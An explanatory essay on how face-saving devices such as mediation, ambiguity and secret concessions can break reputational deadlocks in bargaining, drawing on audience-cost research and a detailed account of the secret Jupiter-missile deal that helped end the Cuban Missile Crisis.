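# Face-saving concessions, mediation and ambiguity as ways out of reputational deadlock

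## Why neither side can afford to be seen yielding

A face-saving device is an arrangement that lets a party to a dispute make concessions without looking weak to the people watching. Unions, companies, litigants and governments all use such devices. They are meant for disputes in which both sides would rather settle than fight, and some terms would suit them both, but they do not agree because each expects to lose standing by doing so.

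Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes how a union can lose its freedom to compromise. The union wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the company could pay $2, and perhaps also that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials then cannot accept much less even if they want to, because they would lose control of the members or their own positions. Suppose management has also told every other union it deals with that $1.60 is its final offer. Both sides might think $1.80 much better than a strike, but they may well end up with a strike anyway.

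The officials would lose *face* by taking $1.80. Face is the public standing that a party loses when others see it yield. A large part of it is *reputation for resolve*, which is how willing others believe a party is to endure losses rather than yield. The *audience* is anyone whose later behaviour depends on what they conclude from a concession. For the union officials, it includes the members, who are also their *principals* (the people for whom they act), and the management, which will make another offer when this contract runs out. For a government, it includes voters, allies and other rivals. A *reputational deadlock* is a failure to settle that persists because each side expects to lose more standing by yielding than it would gain from settling.

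Political scientists use the term *audience costs* for the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down after a public commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In his model, this penalty rises as the public confrontation goes on.

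### The puzzle of costly fights

It is odd that deadlocks of this kind happen at all. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) raises two questions about war. If one side will clearly win, why does the other not give in at the start? And if the two will fight to a standstill, why do they not negotiate before the killing begins? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, both lose something by fighting, so both would have been better off reaching the same final outcome without it, even if one of them thinks the war was worth it. There should therefore be a *settlement range*, a set of terms that both sides prefer to conflict. The ends of this range are the parties' *reservation values*, the worst terms that each would accept rather than have no deal.

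Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why rational states fail to settle within this range. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. He finds a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided, weaker because states can usually add side payments, link the issue to another, or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further and denies that indivisible issues eliminate the range. When an issue seems indivisible in practice, Fearon thinks the cause is domestic politics and similar mechanisms, not the issue itself. Loss of face may well be one of these mechanisms. It harms a side that agrees in a way that fighting would not, so it can close the settlement range even when the disputed issue would be quite easy to split.

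Some concessions hurt the side making them for reasons unrelated to its reputation. Buzard and Horne (2017), in *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, use the example of the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. They argue that Israel hesitates to return the heights because Syria might later use the high ground against it. For the same reason, when Israel abandons a settlement it generally removes the water and electricity and bulldozes the buildings. Hiding or rewording a handover of the heights would not make the ground any less useful to an army.

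### Yielding here and being believed there

The best-known explanation of why a concession on one issue could hurt a party on others is that commitments are interdependent. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his Cold War book *Arms and Influence*, presents the idea as a message from Washington to Moscow that the United States must react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe what it says about another. On this view, Berlin mattered because Soviet leaders would have taken an American retreat there as evidence of what the Americans would do elsewhere and later.

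Schelling imagines an extreme case in which the United States lets the Soviet Union have California and then goes to war over Texas. He jokes that the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, since by giving up California the Americans had as good as promised them Texas. Nobody doubts that a country will defend its own territory. In his view, the task of deterrence is to get opponents to think of some distant place the way they already think of California.

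The opponent is the audience that matters most in this argument. Schelling thought it would be bad if Europeans or Asians came to see Americans as cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets stopped believing American threats. The same reasoning applies wherever two parties will meet again. A negotiator who says "if I gave way to you now, you would think less of me next time" is staking his reputation with the person he is bargaining with. When a party deals with many others, its reputation with them matters too. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for all later accidents.

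How much face a party stands to lose also depends on what people expected of it, which it can't fully control. On Schelling's account, the Berlin Wall embarrassed the American government because some people had expected it to do something about the wall. Officials then had to argue that the East had taken nothing that rightfully belonged to the United States. Inaction would have been less embarrassing if nobody had expected a response. Opponents can also make a retreat more humiliating, sometimes without meaning to, by announcing that it would be a humiliation. Schelling complains that Western governments talked for years as though every Soviet ally were as much a part of the Soviet Union as California is of the United States, and that this obliged Moscow to defend places it might otherwise have let go.

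Scholars disagree about how much observers use a party's behavior in one dispute to predict its behavior in the next, but a deadlock can arise as long as the parties believe that observers do this.

### How the settlement range closes

Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from conflict. A will accept any share of 40 or more, and B will give A as much as 60, since that leaves B with 40. Both will therefore accept any share for A from 40 to 60. This range is 20 wide because the parties together save 20 by not fighting.

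Each party has also publicly claimed the whole prize, so under any division both will lose face by being seen to yield. If that loss is 15 for each, A needs a share of 55 to come out with 40. B also needs 55, so it can give A at most 45, and no settlement exists. Settling would save the parties a combined 20 by avoiding the fight, but they would lose a combined 30 in standing.

If the penalty for being seen to yield falls to 5 for each side, A needs only 45 and B can give up to 55. Both can again accept a settlement that gives A between 45 and 55, although the prize, the odds and the losses from fighting have not changed.

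(A flat loss of 15 whatever the terms is crude. A party that comes away with 58 has surely yielded less than one that comes away with 42. If the loss grew with the size of the concession the numbers would move, but the range could still close.)

A settlement exists as long as the two sides' losses add up to 20 or less, so relieving only one side can be enough. If A's loss drops to nothing and B's stays at 15, any share for A from 40 to 45 suits both, but these are poor terms for A. The side that loses less by yielding ends up yielding, which gives each side a reason to increase its own loss from retreating. If neither side would initially lose face, and A alone makes a public pledge that it would lose 15 by breaking, the range of possible shares for A shrinks from 40–60 to 55–60, and every remaining settlement favours A. If B then makes the same pledge, no settlement is possible.

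Schelling writes that national representatives often seem to make public statements designed to stir up an opinion that permits no concessions, and he warns that such tactics risk stalemate when the position goes beyond what the other side can concede. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009) model this danger formally in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*. When both sides use public commitments for leverage, war becomes an equilibrium outcome (one from which neither side gains by departing alone), even if each has complete information about the other. This cause of war differs from the private information Fearon describes, and better intelligence would not remove it. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau expressed an older version of the worry in his attack on the "vice of publicity", which Wanis-St. John (2016) reviews in *Back Channel Negotiation*. Morgenthau thought that diplomats performing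 before an audience end up making absolute declarations, from which they can retreat only by putting their own government at risk.

Delay makes things worse if audience costs grow as Fearon's model assumes. If each side's loss starts at 5 and rises by 1 a day, the bargaining range narrows from both ends. After five days it contains only an even split, and a day later it is empty. But the prospect of a lasting peace can make a country more willing to back down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates a model of crisis escalation, treats backing down as a kind of investment. A country may accept a relatively large audience cost today, but only if it expects a stable peace in return.

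### What observers learn from a concession

The 15 stands for what a party loses when observers change their minds about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that change in opinion.

Suppose that parties are either weak or tough. Weak parties will endure little to avoid yielding, and tough ones will endure a lot. An observer puts the probability that a certain party is weak at 0.3. In open bargaining, weak parties concede 90% of the time and tough ones 10%. Of 100 parties like this one, 30 are weak and 27 of those concede, while 70 are tough and 7 of those concede. Since 27 of the 34 that concede are weak, an observer who sees this party concede should raise the probability that it is weak to 27/34, or about 0.79.

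Now suppose the party reaches the same terms by another procedure, perhaps by accepting an outsider's proposal to both sides, and that 95% of weak parties and 80% of tough ones accept under this procedure. Of the same 100 parties, 28.5 weak ones and 56 tough ones accept, on average, so the share of accepting parties that are weak is 28.5/84.5, or about 0.34. The party has given up exactly as much as before, but the observer has learned very little, since tough parties accept nearly as often as weak ones.

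| What the observer sees | Share of weak parties that do it | Share of tough parties that do it | Estimate that the party is weak (0.30 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession in open bargaining | 90% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Refusal in open bargaining | 10% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Acceptance under the procedure | 95% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Refusal under the procedure | 5% | 20% | 0.10 |

The refusals belong in the table because a party deciding whether to yield compares how it will look if it yields with how it will look if it holds out. The gap between the two is about 0.75 in open bargaining and about 0.24 under the procedure. If the loss of face is proportional to this gap, and a gap of 0.75 means a loss of 15, then a gap of 0.24 means a loss of a little under 5, which is roughly the level at which the range from 45 to 55 reopened. The percentages are invented, and a real audience will not do this calculation,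 but they show that a face-saving procedure works only if tough parties use it too.

Such a procedure can stop working if tough parties start to avoid it. If only 20% of them accept, acceptance raises the estimate to about 0.67, and accepting the procedure becomes another way of conceding.

Schelling observed that a concession moves a party closer to its opponent's position and also changes the opponent's estimate of how firm the party is. A negotiator who has decided to give way therefore needs an "excuse", preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the opponent himself finds persuasive. The opponent often has reason to help, because he may not get the concession if he treats it as a rout. He does better to supply an argument that the concession was consistent with the other side's position all along. But even when both sides want to undo a commitment that no longer serves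 any purpose, they may be unable to do so by themselves, because each way of undoing it leads to different terms and they disagree about which to use.

The parties can reduce the reputational loss from yielding in several ways. They can hide the concession, as Washington and Moscow hid part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. They can attribute it to a third party, either a *mediator*, who carries messages or proposes terms but cannot impose them, or an *arbitrator*, whose decision the parties have agreed in advance to accept. They can pair it with a gain on another issue, or word it ambiguously so that each side can read it in its own favour. They can also make it mutual, so that each side yields only as the other does.

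## Finding out whether face is the obstacle, and whose opinion matters

None of these devices helps a party that is refusing for some reason other than saving face. Outsiders see only a gap between two offers, which could have several causes, and the parties' own explanations are not very reliable. A negotiator who says "my members would never forgive me" may be telling the truth, or may be bluffing because people who seem unable to yield get better terms.

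A government has a reason to exaggerate how angry its public would be, because the pretence can work. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, asked 799 experts in international affairs about a hypothetical crisis with China. When the crisis was kept private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When the scenario included Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, which reports a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, finds that ordinary people in a threatened country also realise that the leader making the threat would face audience costs. They expect this of dictators as much as of elected leaders.

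### Ruling out the other causes

An adviser or mediator can begin by asking each side, separately and in confidence, what it would accept if nobody ever learned that it had agreed. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, honest parties would give answers that overlap between 40 and 60. If the answers don't overlap even then, disguising the concession can't help. The disputed thing may be too dangerous to hand over, as the Golan Heights may be for Israel, in which case the parties need different terms or a side payment.

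Disagreement about who would win is easy to mistake for loss of face. Suppose A and B have no standing at stake, but each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so they would need 120 between them to settle, and there is only 100. When each side stood to lose 15 in standing, each needed 55, or 110 in total, and they were stuck in much the same way.

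News about the balance of strength can show whether the obstacle is over-optimism or face. If it is over-optimism, agreeing on the odds removes it, because A and B then expect 80 between them from fighting, whatever the odds are. If it is face, agreeing on the odds doesn't narrow the gap. When both accept that A has only a 30% chance, for example, A needs 20 + 15 = 35 and B needs 60 + 15 = 75, which still adds up to 110. So if a lost battle or a frank legal opinion changes what the parties demand without bringing them closer together, over-optimism is probably not what divides them.

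The remaining possibility is that a party likes the terms but doubts that the other side will keep them. The test is whether it would sign if an outsider it trusted held the money or guaranteed performance. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) compared distrust with private information in laboratory games. It found that players fought much more often when they could not commit themselves to a bargain. When power was shifting between them, private information made no significant difference. If one side is growing stronger, it is therefore worth checking for distrust before blaming pride.

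### Signs of a reputational obstacle

The most useful sign that face is the obstacle is that a party offers softer terms in private than in public. The odds of winning and the value of the prize are the same in both settings, so the difference probably comes from who is listening. But a private hint of softer terms commits nobody to anything, and may only be an attempt to find out how far the other side will go. An offer to privately sign terms that the party refuses in public is much better evidence.

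A party may also reject an offer because of who made it. To check this, someone neutral can propose identical terms. If the party accepts them, face may still not have been the obstacle, because the party could reasonably have suspected that its opponent would only offer terms that favoured the opponent. An independent valuation should remove that suspicion, but it won't help a party that fears looking as if it takes orders.

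Quarrels over form, sequence or wording are a third sign. China put economic pressure on Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. The Strategist, in *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo's resolve*, describes the aim as a "rhetorical retreat". Japan's tourism industry and some local governments suffered, but officials would not retract the remarks. The Strategist argues that a retraction would have done far more damage, harming Japan's alliances, its reputation abroad and Takaichi's position at home. The quarrel was also about substance, though, since the remarks concerned what Japan might do in a crisis over Taiwan.

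Arguments over who goes first are similarly ambiguous. A seller who won't ship before the buyer pays may fear being cheated, and an escrow agent who releases the goods and the money together would solve that. If the two still argue over who announces first, they are worried about something else.

### Bargainers who pay to avoid looking weak

Psychologists have tried to show experimentally that face can override material interest. *The Face of Bargaining* reports a two-person game in which players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could make threats, and somewhat less when only one could. They earned the maximum only when neither could make threats. The discussion of these results invokes the players' need to maintain face, but threats can wreck a negotiation for other reasons. A better test would change only how the players look to others.

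In a 1968 experiment by Bert Brown, which Johnson summarises in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (1971), an accomplice systematically exploited all the subjects while they bargained. An audience then told some subjects that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. The humiliated subjects were more likely to retaliate and retaliated more severely, although this meant giving up gains they could have had. The accomplice had treated both groups similarly, so the exploitation alone can't explain the difference. However, Brown's humiliated subjects had already lost face, whereas a bargainer in a deadlock is usually trying not to lose it.

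Johnson studied that situation in his own experiment with 20 male undergraduates in Buffalo. Each student played a "nation" moving along a map towards one of three goals. Goal Z was worth 3,000 points, goal Y was worth 1,000, and a goal that only the student could reach was worth 300. The opponent was an accomplice who also headed for Z and could fine the student. After the student's first move towards Z, the accomplice sent a note threatening a fine of 3,000 points, the full value of Z. Points were worth money, so the sensible response was to turn back.

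A man watched ten of the students and plotted the moves on a large wall map. An attractive woman did the same for the other ten, because earlier work suggested that male students worry more about how they look in front of a woman.

| Response to the threat | Male observer (low need to save face) | Female observer (high need to save face) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied at once | 9 | 2 |
| Defied the threat, then complied | 1 | 4 |
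| Never complied | 0 | 4 |

The difference was statistically significant. On a questionnaire afterwards, the students with the female observer rated their opponent as more foolish and less greedy, and cared less about avoiding the fine. Johnson concluded that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack rather than a move to win money. He recommended delivering threats in private. A public threat may be more believable, but it also puts pressure on its target in front of others.

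This is a very small study, and the woman's presence may have made the students more competitive for reasons that had little to do with looking weak. But the effect was in the same direction as Brown's, and in both studies people acted against their own material interests.

### Which excuses a public accepts

Political scientists have used surveys to study the far larger audiences that governments answer to. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey experiment in China in 2015. It presented a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan and tested five ways a Chinese leader might explain a concession, comparing approval for each with a baseline level of support for conceding. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's "peaceful identity", cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted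 mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats.

A more recent experiment measured the size of such effects in Japan. Nguyen Cao's *To war or not to war* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. They read that China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands (which China calls the Diaoyu Islands), and that their government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. One group read no explanation for backing down, and 21% of that group approved. The other five groups each read one reason.

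| Reason for backing down | Chinese respondents, 2015 | Japanese respondents, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the opponent to an international court | – | Up 21 points, to 42% |
| Heavy casualties | – | Up 17 points, to 38% |
| Military threat | Down (American threats) | Up 15 points, to 36% (Chinese threat of war) |
| United Nations mediation | Up | Up 14 points, to 35% |
| Economic cost | Up | Up 1 point, to 22% (not significant) |
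| Economic sanctions in place of force | Up | – |
| The country's "peaceful identity" | Up | – |

Even with the best excuse, fewer than half the respondents approved of the Japanese government. Losing territory seems to make a concession harder to excuse. Nguyen Cao notes that in an earlier Japanese experiment, where no territory changed hands, about 45% approved without any explanation and about 60% when the United Nations mediated. The court option was popular, but respondents were approving a decision to sue China, which is a way of hitting back, and many may have expected Japan to win. They might be much less forgiving of a government that gave up the islands because it had lost the case.

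The two studies found opposite results for military threats. One possible explanation is Japan's strong anti-war sentiment, which led Nguyen Cao to expect that the Japanese would accept a retreat that avoided war. Another is who made the threat. The Japanese government was avoiding a war with its opponent in the dispute, while the Chinese leader was giving in to another power. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but a mediator who wants Beijing to compromise would be unwise to have Washington threaten it at the same time.

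A government can also get something in return for a concession. In a China Pulse survey, *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), the most common position among Chinese respondents, at 43%, was to negotiate over claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The same share favoured negotiating if Manila ended its defence treaty with Washington. But support for negotiating doesn't show that the public would forgive a leader who signed an agreement.

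These surveys measure approval, which isn't quite the same as face. Voters may object to a retreat because the leader looks weak, or because they think making the threat was incompetent. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), an article on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes an attempt to separate the two by telling respondents whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents thought it would succeed, they approved less of a president who had stayed out from the start, so a president who threatened and then backed down lost less by comparison. Some of what researchers count as a penalty for backing down may therefore be a judgement of competence. A leader being judged on competence needs to persuade voters that the retreat is wise, and political cover for looking weak won't help much.

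### Matching the device to the audience

An excuse that satisfies voters may not protect a leader's reputation abroad. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, studied the dispute between China and Japan and measured reputation at home and abroad separately. Explanations that reduced a leader's costs at home also reduced the damage to reputation among the home public, but they generally did not change the damage to the leader's reputation abroad. United Nations mediation was among the explanations they tested, so a mediator's involvement may reassure voters without impressing a foreign rival.

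The opponent is the hardest audience to manage because it knows what a leader gave up, even if the deal is kept from voters. It can still help that leader with voters at home. Quek (2022), in *Untying Hands*, found that an opponent's reassurances, appeals to shared norms and even counterthreats could reduce the public backlash against backing down. Boasting by the opponent has the reverse effect. In an experiment during the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and John Koo (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, found that the Chinese government could limit the political damage from de-escalating by presenting it as a win. American claims of victory could undermine this, even when the Americans had backed down.

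Promises to allies are harder to explain away than threats to enemies. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu (2023), in *Reneging on Alliances*, found that several excuses that reduce domestic backlash over an abandoned threat did not do so for an abandoned alliance, although the prospect of high costs did. Third-party intervention doesn't always help either. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, found that bargainers with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention.

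To choose a device, a party has to know whose later behaviour it is worried about, what those people will find out anyway, and what they would conclude from it. The entries below for the domestic public have some experimental support. Most of the others are inferred from what each audience can see.

| Audience | What it knows | Devices that can work | Devices that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The whole bargain | A mediator's proposal or an arbitrator's ruling, if tough parties accept these too; linkage; small steps that both sides take | Secrecy; ambiguous wording about terms that it negotiated itself |
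| Other rivals | Published terms and visible events | Secrecy, unless the deal leaks; court rulings; ambiguous wording; linkage with a visible gain | Excuses that appeal only to voters at home; linkage with a gain that stays secret |
| Allies | Published terms and anything that affects their own security | Court rulings; linkage with a gain that they share | Secrecy or vague wording about a concession at their expense |
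| Domestic public | What the government and the press report | Secrecy, unless the deal leaks; United Nations mediation; going to court; linkage; ambiguous wording | Political cover, when voters object to the leader's judgement |
| Principal, such as a client or union members | The terms, if it must approve them or live with them | An arbitrator's ruling; a neutral mediator's proposal; linkage with a gain that the principal values | Secrecy about terms that it must approve; wording that hides a cost it will later have to pay |

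## Conceding in secret

A party that worries about how voters or allies would react to a concession can make it without telling them. The best-documented example is President John F. Kennedy's promise to take American nuclear missiles out of Turkey, which was part of the settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile bases in Cuba. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade of the island. The United States had fifteen Jupiter missiles of its own in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes them as a military liability. They took hours to fire, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were therefore useful only for striking first, and were more likely to attract an attack than to deter one.

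But Turkey's leaders valued the prestige the missiles gave them, and American officials were concerned about their own country's prestige. Kennedy's administration had installed the Jupiters in late 1961 to honour an agreement made by President Eisenhower. Earlier that year a State Department official had advised against cancelling them, mainly because doing so might seem weak after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken a hard line at the Vienna summit. Secrecy was therefore best suited to a concession like removing the Jupiters, which would do the United States little military harm but could do it a lot of political harm if it was seen to act under Soviet pressure.

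### The offer of 27 October

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October implied that he would withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he asked for more. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) contains notes from that day's meeting of the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership. One speaker, apparently Khrushchev, said that if the Soviets could also get rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". The leaders ordered Moscow radio to broadcast the new demand.

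Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, dropped Pakistan but wanted the trade over Turkey to be fully public. The Soviet Union would pledge at the United Nations to remove its missiles from Cuba, American representatives would declare that the United States would remove its own from Turkey, and United Nations inspectors would verify both removals.

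President Kennedy answered Khrushchev partly in public and partly in private. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962), which the government released to the press, responded to the letter of 26 October. Kennedy left the issue of the missiles in Turkey to his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone that evening.

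Dobrynin cabled his account to Moscow the same night, and the National Security Archive has published a translation. Robert Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets stopped work on their bases there and made the weapons unusable. When Dobrynin asked about the American bases in Turkey, Robert Kennedy answered that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said the president's greatest problem was discussing the matter publicly, because announcing a withdrawal now would "seriously tear apart NATO". Washington would need four or five months to remove the bases, and the president could say nothing about it in public. Robert Kennedy asked for a reply the next day, but called this a request and not an ultimatum. Dobrynin replied that his government would not accept an ultimatum anyway.

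McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later recalled a further condition, that any Soviet reference to the promise would void it. Dobrynin's cable contains no such warning.

Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October without mentioning Turkey. In a second letter that day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), he agreed to keep the subject confidential but wrote down what Robert Kennedy had promised, including the four-to-five-month timetable. On 30 October Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to take the letter back.

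### Two accounts of the same meetings

Robert Kennedy (1962) told the secretary of state that he had refused any deal over Turkey, in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*. He was just as firm when he described returning the letter, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). Dobrynin (1962) gave a very different account of the same conversation about the letter in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*.

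| Point | Robert Kennedy's memoranda | Dobrynin's cables |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a deal | No deal was possible, and Dobrynin said he understood this | Robert Kennedy twice confirmed an "understanding" |
| Four or five months | Time in which he expected the matter to be resolved with NATO | The minimum time Washington needed to remove the bases |
| Why the letter went back | It misrepresented their conversation | It might surface one day and ruin Robert Kennedy's career |

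Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Robert Kennedy was writing for the files about a promise that, according to Dobrynin, he did not want on paper. Dobrynin was reporting to superiors who would have welcomed a firm commitment. But Dobrynin's version is more believable, because Robert Kennedy's first memorandum originally included the four or five months, in a sentence that someone later crossed out by hand. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir, also admitted in 1989 that he had removed a passage treating the missiles as part of the deal.

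The Americans could still tell themselves that they had made no bargain. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who had suggested the message, wanted Robert Kennedy to pass it on only as information, because Rusk thought the Jupiters were coming out anyway.

### How much the promise mattered

Khrushchev may have been ready to retreat without the secret American pledge to remove the Jupiter missiles. According to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), he decided on 25 October to turn back ships carrying more missiles to Cuba. The agreement to dismantle the bases comes before any mention of Dobrynin's report in the notes of the meeting on 28 October, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962). In his memoirs, Khrushchev called the pledge "symbolic" because the Jupiters were obsolete.

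On the other hand, Khrushchev claimed in his confidential letter of 28 October that he had taken Kennedy's promise into account in all the proposals in his public message. He had an obvious motive to say so, since he wanted Kennedy to keep the promise. The Presidium notes are also very terse, and Khrushchev could have heard about Dobrynin's meeting before his colleagues discussed it. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose commentary accompanies the cable in the National Security Archive collection, argue that Robert Kennedy's combination of warning and reassurance succeeded where threats alone might have failed. The evidence better fits a more modest claim, that the promise made it easier to accept a retreat Khrushchev was already considering.

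It is unclear whether Kennedy needed the secrecy. Bernstein could not establish whether, if Khrushchev had insisted on a public pledge, Kennedy would have given one or invaded Cuba.

### Taking the missiles out

The promise was harder to keep than to make, because Turkey had to agree. The Turkish defence minister worried that removal would hurt his country's confidence in the United States, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. American officials presented the removal as modernisation, with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing obsolete missiles. Removing only the Turkish Jupiters would have looked suspicious, so they also removed the ones in Italy, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed.

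Turkey also received compensation. The National Security Archive (2023) describes an offer of early delivery of fighter-bombers, the reversal of planned cuts in military aid, and a submarine visit to the port of Izmir. Dismantling in Turkey began on 15 April 1963, and the last Jupiter there came down on 24 April, almost six months after the promise and about a month later than Robert Kennedy had indicated.

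### Why hiding one side's concession can be enough

In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A loses no standing if it concedes in secret, which reopens the range from 40 to 45 even though everyone can still see B yield.

Washington was in roughly A's position and Moscow in B's. Khrushchev couldn't hide the withdrawal of missiles that American planes were photographing, but Kennedy could hide why the Jupiters were leaving. A's share in the example is small because A has to compensate B for its public embarrassment, and the removal of the Jupiters can be seen as compensation of this kind.

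However, a secret concession does not restore B's standing with the public. Khrushchev could not boast publicly that the Jupiter missiles were being removed from Turkey. But Sorensen recalled that Kennedy thought it would help Khrushchev to be able to tell his colleagues on the Presidium.

### Threatening in private

Secrecy also affects whether a threat works. The usual view is that audience costs make a public threat more believable than a private one. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader receiving the threat may have an audience too, and in his model both governments answer to a domestic public.

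A simplified game shows the reasoning. A first threatens B, either publicly or privately. B then gives way or refuses. If B refuses, A either fights or backs down. B holds the whole prize of 100, and A demands 45 of it. B expects 40 from a fight and would keep all 100 if A backed down. B doesn't know how much A would suffer in a fight, so it has to guess how likely A is to carry out the threat.

If A makes the threat publicly, it would lose face by backing down, so B takes the threat seriously. But if B gave way, it would now lose 15 in standing on top of the 45. That would leave it with 40, the same as fighting. B is therefore indifferent if it is certain that A will fight, and otherwise has no reason to give way.

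If the threat is private, B can give way unseen and end up with 55. A can also back down unseen, which makes its threat less believable. If B thinks there is a 75% chance that A will fight, refusing is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55, the same as giving way. A private threat that B thinks is 75% likely to be genuine is therefore as compelling as a public one that B is certain is genuine.

A more believable threat can even be less effective if it is made in public. If B thinks a private threat is 80% likely to be carried out, refusing is worth 52 to B, which is less than giving way is worth, so B gives way. If the threat is public and B thinks it is 95% likely to be carried out, refusing is worth 43 and giving way only 40, so B refuses and the two probably fight.

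Kurizaki finds more generally that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, which he illustrates with the Alaska boundary dispute. The missile crisis fits his argument only in part. Robert Kennedy's warning was a private threat of limited credibility, since he admitted to Dobrynin that the Soviets would probably retaliate in Europe, which, as Lebow and Stein observe, made an American attack less believable. But Khrushchev gave way publicly, while President Kennedy conceded in secret to a demand that Moscow had broadcast on the radio.

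### Whether anyone believes a private threat

The argument fails if private threats have no credibility. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023 preprint, not peer reviewed) tested this in a conjoint experiment on a sample of Americans. Such experiments vary several features of an imaginary crisis at once to estimate the effect of each. Both public and private threats made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats worked better, apparently because of audience costs, but the effect was small.

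During the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, White House officials seem to have given more weight to private Soviet statements than to public ones. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min photographed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis. They used text analysis and machine learning to measure, week by week, how much resolve the Soviets expressed in private and in public, and how resolved the White House thought they were. They used reports in *The New York Times* to track Soviet actions. Public actions had by far the largest effect on the White House's view of Soviet resolve, followed by private statements and then public ones.

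They argue that governments produce too many public statements for officials to follow and aim them at several audiences at once, while private messages are rarer and have a definite recipient. Their evidence is a better guide to how governments react than a survey of citizens, but it covers only one crisis and one side's judgements. The Soviets may also have saved their private warnings for the matters they cared about most, in which case privacy itself did not make the warnings persuasive.

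*Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023) similarly argues that during the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew the other might bluff in private, but still thought private messages reflected the other side's real beliefs better than public ones did.

Kurizaki's argument can hold even if private threats are somewhat less believable than public ones. In the simplified game, A can lose up to 25 percentage points of credibility by threatening privately without ending up worse off, so a small disadvantage like the one in the American experiment may well be worth accepting. These studies don't test whether leaders actually give way more readily when nobody is watching.

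### How to make a secret concession

The parties first need to divide the settlement into a public part and a secret part. The public part has to make sense by itself, because outsiders will ask why each side accepted it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the public part was a Soviet withdrawal of missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Observers could believe that both sides had accepted this exchange without suspecting a secret one.

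The parties to a secret concession should list the people who must know about it. Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew of the deal to trade the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. The people who carry out a concession often don't need to know the reason for it. The Air Force removed the Jupiters without knowing about the deal, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the official in charge not to ask why he had the job. People who can veto the concession are a bigger problem, because they need some other reason to agree and may want compensation, as Turkey did.

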